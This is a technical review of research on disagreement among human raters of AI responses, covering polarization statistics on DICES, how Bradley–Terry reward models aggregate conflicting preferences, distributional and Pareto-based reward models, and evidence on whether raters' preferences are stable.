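The definition of inherent polarization guarantees a score of zero for every DICES conversation, whatever divides the raters. Three people who give the same answer have a score of zero, and among any seven people choosing from three answers, at least three must choose the same one. Every DICES conversation has far more than seven raters. The score therefore can't show that demographic groups, or any other meaningful groups, explain their disagreement.

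Their second statistic, *apunim*, is more informative. It compares the average polarization within a demographic group with that of random groups of the same size:

apunim = (group − random) / (1 − random)

If random groups average 0.40 and women average 0.25, apunim is (0.25 − 0.40)/0.60 = −0.25. According to the formula, a negative value means that women are less divided than a random group, so gender accounts for some of the polarization. The paper explains the signs the other way round, which makes its results easy to misread.

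Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos calculate polarization for each conversation, then average the results. Pooling the ratings first could hide a division between groups. If women object to one comment and men to another, the pooled ratings would look split within each group.

The apunim analysis of DICES used only the question about unfair bias and included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. In DICES-350, apunim was significant only for African American raters (−0.043) and Asian raters (+0.066). By the formula, African American raters were slightly less divided than a random group and Asian raters slightly more, which fits the pattern in GRASP. But in DICES-990, the value for African American raters was +0.091. The change could be due to different conversations or different raters, since DICES-990 has only 11 Black raters. The paper's two lists of results for DICES-990 also disagree.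 For example, one gives −0.046 for the oldest raters and the other gives +0.019.

The significance test is also too lenient. As described, it compares the observed value with the mean of 100 random groupings. If random groupings give values around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, an observed value of 0.02 is unremarkable. But the mean of 100 such values has a standard error of 0.005, so the test would place 0.02 four standard errors from the mean.

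The random groups are also redrawn for each comment, whereas a demographic group contains the same people for every comment. The 9,077 ratings by African American raters in DICES-350 come from 29 people, so a few unusual individuals could produce what looks like a group effect. GRASP's shuffling avoids this problem because it keeps each person's answers together.

### From group averages to individuals

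Even when groups differ on average, a group can stand in for its members only if those members are similar to each other. In the model without interactions, a randomly chosen woman is stricter than an otherwise similar man about 57% of the time, and a randomly chosen Black rater is stricter than an otherwise similar White rater about 54% of the time. Both figures are close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure for South Asian and White raters is 81%, but that comparison may partly reflect the difference between raters in India and the US.

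Some individual conversations divide groups much more sharply. Homan and colleagues describe one that mentions a lynching tree. In their data, 70% of 23 Black raters and 36% of 25 White raters called the conversation unsafe. Predicting "unsafe" for the Black raters and "not unsafe" for the White raters would be right for about 32 of these 48 people, or 67%, compared with 52% for predicting "unsafe" for everyone. Knowing a rater's race helps here, but the prediction is still wrong for a third of them. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't represent the typical one.

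In DICES-350, sharing a demographic label does little to make raters agree. *AltRA-Test* (2026) divides the raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, and finds that agreement within the groups ranges from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the whole pool. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also describes the demographic signal in DICES as weak. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from group patterns.

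Demographic groups can still matter when the question is whether a result holds within each group. *AltRA-Test* checks whether language models could replace human raters. Four models passed when it drew panels from the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 groups. Two of the others failed only with Latinx raters.

The most direct test of whether groups can stand in for individuals would hide all of a person's ratings and predict them from that person's demographics. Homan and colleagues hide one rating at a time, so the model can estimate how strict the rater is from that person's other ratings. Their results therefore don't show how well demographics would predict a new person's ratings.

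### Latent structure in DICES

There appears to be no published factor analysis, latent-class analysis or item-response study of how many hidden traits separate the DICES raters, though a limited search could have missed one. But the model that Homan and colleagues fitted without demographics is a simple item-response model with one hidden trait per rater, strictness. Letting raters also differ in how they respond to severity improves the model, which is modest evidence that one trait isn't enough.

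The closest latent-class analysis, *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023), uses another dialogue-safety dataset and sorts utterances, not raters, into two hidden classes. A user who labels 91% of the utterances in one class "safe" and 86% of those in the other "unsafe" is a helper if the first class is the safe one and a troll if it isn't. The labels alone don't determine which class is safe, so the analysis assumes that the larger one is.

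DICES-350 would be a good dataset for comparing how well models with one trait, two traits, or several rater types predict held-out ratings. Researchers could then compare the resulting traits with the raters' demographics to see whether the main disagreements follow demographic groups at all.

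## What can be recovered without rater identifiers?

The model that Homan and colleagues fitted to DICES depends on knowing which ratings came from the same person. HH doesn't record which comparisons share a rater. It still contains traces of disagreement, because hidden context, including the rater's identity, affects which responses win and how reliably.

### How pooled comparisons become a ranking

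When raters disagree, a single reward model combines their judgements by some rule, even if nobody chose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. In their version, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating a response picked at random from the full set, with a comparison against itself counted as half a win.

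Their example has three responses whose values depend on a hidden context. Here the contexts are three groups of raters.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | B, A, C |

Response A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B has the higher Borda count, because 90% of raters prefer it to C. A's count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, and B's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60.

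The Bradley–Terry fit reproduces this order because it chooses scores that make each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If the data contain every pair equally often, a response with more total wins gets a higher score. In the example, B's fitted score is about 0.15 above A's, so the model predicts that 46% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do. If the collectors had shown raters only A and B, the same method would have ranked A first.

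Borda count uses only the order of each rater's preferences, so A would have the same count if the first group valued it at 100 instead of 10. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme tastes, but it also explains why the college-admissions assistant offers less information about the Pell Grant, no matter how much a minority of students need it.

The Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. This condition fails when only some responses divide raters, as in the table.

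No other method of fitting comparisons can always recover the average values either. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. If raters always choose the response they value more, both populations split 50–50, and no amount of comparison data can show which response is better on average. Rater identifiers wouldn't help, because they show who prefers B but not how strongly.

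Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. In the three-response example, if slightly more than a tenth of all raters, each of whom likes A best, falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would lose enough wins for A to overtake it.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model that can give any response any score. A real reward model meets these conditions only roughly. Where a prompt has only two responses, Borda count is the same as a majority vote.

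### Predicting a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and assumes that the scores follow a normal curve:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The other version, called categorical, predicts the probability of each of ten evenly spaced scores, so its distribution can have several peaks.

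Comparisons contain information about the spread of a response's scores because a divisive response wins and loses less predictably. Suppose a poor response has a mean score of −1, a middling one 0 and a good one 1, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The middling response would beat the poor one 92% of the time and the good one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation were 3, it would beat them 63% and 37% of the time. Both patterns suggest middling quality, but only the second suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge the response.

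Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where each response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's value is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its value is twice the number in half of all contexts and zero in the rest, so its average value is still the number. The Borda formula ranks a response at 0.9 equal to one at 0.4. The ordinary reward model closely followed that ranking, while the distributional versions correctly gave wide distributions to the responses above 0.8.

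### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

A reward model trained on all of HH receives no label for whether a comparison reflects helpfulness or harmlessness. In the original data, however, the model could infer this from the prompt, because the harmlessness part consists mostly of prompts written to provoke harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time.

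They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model, on each criterion separately and on the combined data. To measure hidden context, they used

r² = variance of the mean scores across responses / (that variance + average variance within a response)

If the mean scores have a variance of 3 and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.75. A lower r² means hidden context accounts for more of the variation.

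| Training data | r², normal curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the combined data, so the method detected that the judgements followed conflicting criteria. But an r² of 0.53 corresponds to mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. An analyst who has only the combined data therefore couldn't tell whether 0.53 is low.

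This test resembles a planted-signal control because the relabeling made the conflict much stronger than in the original data. The hidden variable was also the criterion, not the rater. The result shows that the method can detect a large, deliberately strengthened conflict, but not that it can detect differences in taste among HH's 115 raters.

The predicted distributions also helped resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues paired a safe response with a harmful one for each prompt and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. An ordinary reward model did so for 52.4% of prompts when trained on helpfulness alone, and for 3.7% when trained on harmlessness alone. The second model judged helpfulness no better than chance, with an accuracy of 49.5%. The table shows the models trained on both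 criteria.

| Reward model | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from scoring each response by a low percentile of its predicted distribution. When the two distributional models used the mean instead, both did worse than the ordinary model. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe response has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their 1st percentiles are about −1.3 and −0.2, so the safe response ranks higher despite its lower mean.

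Later work has mainly changed the shape of the distribution. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes successors that predict a normal curve, a set of category probabilities or a fixed series of quantiles, and proposes a model whose distribution has no fixed shape. All of these methods describe each response separately.

### The same rater behind many judgements

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that separate distributions lose "persistent annotator identity", the fact that the same person made many judgements. In the two invented populations below, raters value two answers from the same assistant.

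| | First answer | Second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, half the raters | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Population 1, the other half | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Population 2, half the raters | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Population 2, the other half | 1 | 9 | 10 |

In both populations, each answer is worth 9 to half the raters and 1 to the other half, so a model that predicts a distribution for each answer would give identical results for the two. In the first population, raters who value one answer highly also value the other highly, so the assistant serves half the people well and the other half badly. In the second, raters who value one answer highly put a low value on the other, so the assistant serves everyone equally.

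Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues make this objection about tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot. They accept that separate distributions are enough when a language model gives a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own distribution. This is reasonable for screening one answer, but less reassuring for an assistant that answers the same person many times. Separate distributions also don't help predict a rater's next judgement from earlier ones.

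The problem can arise even within a single comparison, because distributional preference learning draws the two responses' scores independently. Suppose half the raters value A at 9 and B at 8, and the rest value A at 2 and B at 1. Everyone prefers A, but independent draws from these distributions would put A ahead only 75% of the time, because they sometimes combine one rater's low value for A with another rater's high value for B. To predict that everyone prefers A, the model has to fit distributions that differ from the real ones.

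Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions. They start with many random candidates and go through the comparisons in random order. At each one, they discard the candidates that rank the pair wrongly, unless all of them do, and they stop when one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. They repeat this with new random orders, make small random changes to the survivors and start again with those. Different orders favour different groups because a comparison from one group tends to eliminate candidates that suit the other.

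Without noise, the best reward function for each group is provably Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative satisfies all the same comparisons and some others as well. But a Pareto-optimal reward function need not be the best one for any group. If anonymous choices split evenly between A and B, and evenly between C and D, a reward function for each of the four possible combinations of preferences is Pareto-optimal, even if only two of those combinations describe real raters. A method that finds Pareto-optimal reward functions can therefore include the right ones without showing which they are.

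In an experiment on artificial data, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues matched a reward function to a group by using a set of comparisons known to come from that group, equal in size to 2% of the training data. Training needs no identifiers, but this last step uses the same kind of information that identifiers would provide.

Other experiments simulated two groups with conflicting preferences. In a grid world, each group preferred a different door, and with a robot arm, one group wanted safe movements and the other wanted speed. The method found good solutions for both groups, while the comparison method in the grid world found one for only one group. On the jailbreak test, the method scored the harmful response higher for 17.6% of prompts when it averaged over its reward functions and for 15.0% when it used their 10th percentile, compared with 13.4% for the categorical version of distributional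 preference learning. This test scores single responses, so knowledge of a rater's other judgements has little chance to help.

### Two coffee drinkers

The right model can sometimes separate raters without identifiers. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, imagine one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, one of them judges two coffees of random temperatures, and nobody records which person it was. The hot-coffee drinker makes 60% of the comparisons.

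A model that assumes a single rater learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes. The cause isn't that the data contain two favourite temperatures. When Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one rater who liked both iced and hot coffee, the same kind of model recovered both peaks from 32,768 comparisons. Their formulas imply very different choices in the two cases:

| Comparison | One rater who likes both | Two raters |
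|---|---|---|
| Iced preferred to lukewarm | 98% | 40% |
| Hot preferred to lukewarm | 96% | 57% |

When two raters have different favourite coffee temperatures, lukewarm coffee does well because each rater prefers it to the other's favourite. An analyst can use this pattern without rater identifiers, because the choice rates across the range of temperatures match what two such raters would produce and no single set of scores fits them.

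Dumoulin and colleagues report that a model with a hidden variable for the rater separated the two people's preferences. Anonymous choices about one pair reveal only an average, but separation is possible here because the data contain many pairs on one scale and the model assumes a particular form for each person's choices. The analyst also had to know in advance that there were two raters. Even then, the analyst couldn't tell from the data whether the choices came from two people with fixed tastes or from one person whose taste switched at random between comparisons.

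The same approach failed to separate the simulated raters in a larger experiment with text, although there were again only two and their tastes were clearly opposed. One liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and the other liked sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained as if there were one rater wrote far more medium-length sentences than either rater wanted. Dumoulin and colleagues call finding groups of raters without identifiers an open problem and suggest recording identifiers where possible.

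### Two peaks from a few ratings

Several ratings of the same response provide more direct evidence of disagreement than anonymous comparisons do. Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2, in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43.49% of responses had ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24.34% had both low and high ratings. They take this as evidence that disagreement is often clustered or polarised.

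However, a small set of ratings can look clustered by chance. Suppose all raters are alike and every response is equally good, so each rating is an independent draw from a single-peaked distribution, with probabilities of 2%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 25% for the scores 0 to 4. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if three or five such people rated each response. In these rows, 0 and 1 count as low, 3 and 4 count as high, and clusters count as separated when an unused score lies between them.

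| Ratings | At least 2 points apart | Separated clusters | Low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 43.49% | 28.20% | 24.34% |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 41.99% | 27.79% | 24.24% |
| Invented, three identical raters | 46% | 28% | 25% |
| Invented, five identical raters | 73% | 24% | 41% |

Three identical raters would produce almost exactly the reported figures, so these percentages alone are not evidence of groups. This invented case is unrealistic because real responses differ in quality, and it doesn't prove that HelpSteer2's disagreement is noise. The percentages also depend heavily on how many people rate each response.

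Helpfulness and correctness have similar figures, which is another reason for caution about attributing the polarisation to differences in values. People can reasonably want different kinds of help, but correctness depends much less on taste, so if differences in values caused most of the polarisation, helpfulness should be clearly more polarised. Careless ratings, different knowledge and different uses of the scale could affect both equally.

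Wang and colleagues find a similar pattern in MultiPref, where raters take opposite sides on which response is better overall for 45.64% of pairs. Four raters who each independently picked the better response 85% of the time would split this way on 48% of pairs. On harmlessness, raters agreed completely in 87.11% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that raters disagree more on subjective attributes, but it could also mean that most of the responses were plainly harmless.

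The diffusion reward model can represent a score distribution with two peaks. It turns a random number into a score by removing noise in ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. By default it repeats this 32 times, and the 32 scores form a distribution with no preset shape. The main version learned from 569,000 examples with scores on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence.

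On helpfulness in HelpSteer2, the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted distributions and the human ratings was 0.804 points, compared with 1.030 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. The Wasserstein distance is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The model also did better than the baseline on the two other measures of distance. On correctness, it did better on Wasserstein distance but slightly worse on the other two.

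The model predicted separated peaks for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within 1 point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least 2 points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Its predictions therefore reflect human disagreement to some extent, but it often predicts separated peaks where people nearly agree. By these figures, about 53% of responses with separated peaks in their predictions have ratings at least 2 points apart, compared with 43% of all responses.

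The predicted spread also includes uncertainty unrelated to taste. On a benchmark of questions with verifiable answers, including mathematics and coding, Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of decisions with the highest predicted uncertainty, which raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.81 percentage points. The spread is therefore useful for deciding when to trust the model, but a wide distribution for a mathematical answer probably reflects uncertainty about whether the answer is right.

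To test whether two peaks come from groups of raters, an analyst would need to link each rater's ratings across responses. The peaks reflect lasting differences between raters if the people who rate one divisive response low also tend to agree with each other about the next, but not if a different random set of people gives the low ratings each time.

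## Does each rater hold a stable preference?

Nearly all the models described so far give each rater one fixed value, whether it is an offset, a set of weights, a type or an ideal point. They treat any change in the rater's answers to the same question as random noise around that value. But people's preferences may change from day to day, and people may form some of them only when asked.

### What unstable answers do to a fit

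Suppose a rater who sees the same pair twice makes the same choice 80% of the time. If the rater picks a favourite with probability p in every pair, and the two choices are independent, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

which gives p = 0.89. A model that knew the rater's favourite in every pair would be right 89% of the time. But the same repeat rate could come from a rater who is certain about 60% of pairs and picks at random on the other 40%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Even a perfect model would then be right only 80% of the time. These are the two extremes, so a repeat rate of 80% limits accuracy to somewhere between 80% and 89%.

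Unstable answers can also look like differences between raters. Suppose everyone has the same taste for detail and picks the more detailed answer with probability 0.89. Over ten pairs, about 30% of raters will pick it every time, and about 9% will pick it seven times or fewer. Fitting each rater separately would give these people different weights on detail. Shrinkage and held-out tests protect against this mistake, because random differences don't recur in new judgements.

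They offer less protection if some raters are persistently less consistent than others. Suppose a distracted rater has the same taste as an attentive one but picks the detailed answer only 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry score gap is 2.1 for the attentive rater and 0.4 for the distracted one, so a low-rank model would represent the distracted rater as caring about detail only a fifth as much. New judgements would match this wrong estimate for as long as the rater stays distracted.

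Moods that last a whole session cause a similar problem. Suppose that, of the variance of 100 in raters' offsets in the earlier shrinkage example, only 60 is lasting and the other 40 comes from the rater's mood that day. After 20 ratings, the usual formula gives the rater's own average a weight of 0.8, which is right for predicting more ratings from the same session. For a session next week, the best weight is 60/(100 + 25) = 0.48. If a rater scores 16 points below average today, the best prediction for next week is about 8 points below average, whereas the usual weight would give about 13.

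No split of the data within one session can reveal this error, so Raj's split of PRISM by time doesn't rule it out. Eldagla and colleagues' fits agree across random seeds, but that doesn't rule it out either, since every fit used the same answers.

### Is there always a preference to find?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should ask whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway. The paper sorts raters' answers into four categories:

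- *Non-attitude:* the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- *Constructed preference:* the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.
- *Measurement artifact:* the answer reflects a problem with the task or the rater's attention, such as a misread response.
- *Genuine preference:* the answer reflects a real attitude, although the rater may not have fully settled on it.

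One objection is that statistical models already allow for inconsistency. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a Bradley–Terry model can represent that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for answers that vary with the wording or order of presentation.

The objection is sound if the only aim is to predict choices, because a rater with no preference and a rater who is evenly torn will both pick A half the time, and no model can predict either one's choices better than chance. The difference matters for how developers use the answers. Asking about accuracy and tone separately might help the torn rater give a clearer answer, while developers have nothing to personalise for the rater with no preference.

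### Repeated ratings in PRISM

To find inconsistent answers in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person gave very different scores to similar material. They then narrowed the search:

| Requirement | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Same rater, similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses | 65 |
| Same language model | 44 |

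The scores in the final 44 pairs differ by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes include one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". Another rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

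These cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the search selected them for inconsistency. Calculating a rate would require the number of identical repeats with scores less than 15 points apart, which the paper doesn't give. The 136 pairs are 20% of the 683 pairs with similar prompts, but in 70 of them the rater was scoring different responses to the same prompt and may have liked one more. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, but the paper doesn't explain why this total is so much larger than 683.

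Kirk and colleagues also found the cases described earlier, in which one person scored identical responses from different models. These cases are a separate set and a less selective check. Most of those people gave both copies nearly the same score.

Many of the repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as separate occasions probably come from a single turn. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a rater thanked the model for its advice and scored two identical replies about investing money 100 and 50. The same person is unlikely to have had that exchange twice, word for word. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, perhaps because the rater left one slider in the middle. Such cases would be weak evidence about whether a preference lasts. The greeting is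 stronger evidence, because its three scores must come from at least two turns.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so this result follows largely from how they defined the categories.

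### Similar requests in different words

PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared their scores on seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which the researchers judged equivalent. On those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%). One rater scored two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

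This is better evidence of instability than the PRISM cases because it also includes the consistent raters, but it covers only three pairs of prompts. On the reactor pair, the average scores also differed by 15 points, so raters as a group found one wording more harmful. A model with a term for each prompt would capture that shared difference, and only the remaining variation would count as a rater's own inconsistency.

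The paper's overall rate for PluriHarms is higher, at 240 of 673 cases (36%), but that rate includes the four pairs that the researchers did not consider equivalent. By the definitions in the appendix, in about 106 of the 240 cases the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. For this comparison, they measured consistency by how much a rater's scores vary among different prompts on one theme, relative to randomly chosen prompts. A rater who sees large differences in harm within a theme would count as inconsistent, even if they would repeat every score exactly. The gap may therefore reflect different views of harm. It is also unclear how often removing the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict. The main text reports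 18.6% of prompts, while the appendix counts 17 prompts, which would be 11% of all 150.

### Reading and listening

If preferences depend on the situation, the format of a response could change them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 new raters score the responses. About half of the raters read the text, and the rest listened to synthetic speech. Each response received about nine scores in each format.

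On average, the new readers scored the responses 0.4 points higher than the original PRISM participants did, a difference well within chance. The listeners scored them 7.3 points higher. The close match for text shows only that the new readers used the same part of the scale overall. The average difference would have been zero even if they had scored half the responses 20 points higher and the other half 20 points lower.

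The readers and listeners, as groups, preferred the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because many prompts had no clear winner. Where AI raters rated the two responses about equally, one person's scores matched their own group's choice only about half the time. Without a second group of readers, we can't tell how often two groups using the same format would disagree.

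However, noise doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Broukhim and colleagues' statistical model fitted clearly better when it let the effect of format on preferences vary by prompt. Format can therefore be part of the hidden context. The study can't show whether any individual's preference changed, because each person used only one format.

It also provides some evidence about stability within a session. Average scores did not drift over the 20 prompts each person rated. But raters in both formats favoured whichever response they saw or heard second. If the order isn't randomised, a model could wrongly attribute this bias to a preference for some feature of the second response.

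### Asking the same people again

Repeating a question after enough time has passed tests stability directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

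If the choices were forced, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that the maximum accuracy was between 68% and 80%. But these participants could also answer "about the same", and a tie on the second occasion would count as a failure to repeat the choice, so participants may have reversed fewer than 32% of their choices. With 75 pairs, the 95% interval for the repeat rate is about 57% to 79%, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for there being only ten participants.

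The lower rate for slight preferences is consistent with the assumption of a stable rater, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will repeat a choice less often when the gap between two scores is smaller.

Saravanan and colleagues' measure of lasting disagreement can't be applied here, because everyone judged their own queries and no two people judged the same pair. Broukhim and colleagues cite agreement of 73–77% between people comparing summaries, and 63% for HH. If people repeat their own choices only about 68% of the time on similar material, there may be little stable disagreement for a rater model to estimate. But these figures come from different tasks, so they can't establish that.

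*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) has more evidence on whether preferences change over time, although its participants chose between patients rather than AI responses. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers were less stable in scenarios with more trade-offs between the patients' characteristics. The models fitted to a person's choices also became less similar as the time between sessions increased. Independent random errors would make two sessions equally different whether they were a day or a month apart, so this result suggests that people's preferences, or the way they approached the task, changed.

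People may not notice such changes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between AI responses, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 200 trials. Some participants who didn't report the swap gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had retained something of their first judgement. A rater's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the preference is stable, but the experiment doesn't show whether these people would make the same choice again.

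Judgements about AI responses can be stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were and saw some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order. Individuals' ratings were highly stable, but agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. Rater models need this combination of individual stability and disagreement between raters, but the study measured judgements of similarity rather than preferences.

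New datasets could include such repeats at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person, preferably in a different session. That would be enough to estimate average consistency across many raters but not to rank individuals, because with 20 repeats and a true repeat rate of 80%, the standard error for one person is 9 percentage points.

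### Stable habits in many judgements

A rater's habits may become clear over many answers, even if single answers are noisy. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who judged how two sentences were related and explained each answer. The researchers converted each label and explanation into an embedding and removed the part it shared with the embedding of the sentences. They then trained a classifier to tell from what remained which of the four people had written it.

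The classifier identified which of the four people wrote a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. The test sentences were new to the classifier, so the four people had habits that carried over across items.

Much of this signal may be writing style, which scores and choices don't contain. Features such as explanation length and the use of quotations were enough to identify the writer 50.2% of the time. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured stability across items, not across days, and four people are too few to represent raters in general. A second dataset, in which four people judged paraphrases, showed the same pattern.

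Identifying a rater from many judgements is also much easier than predicting the next judgement. Suppose one rater picks the more detailed answer 60% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time. An analyst can tell which of the two is choosing 60% of the time from a single choice, and about 92% of the time from 50 choices. But even an analyst who knows which rater is choosing can predict the next choice only 60% of the time.
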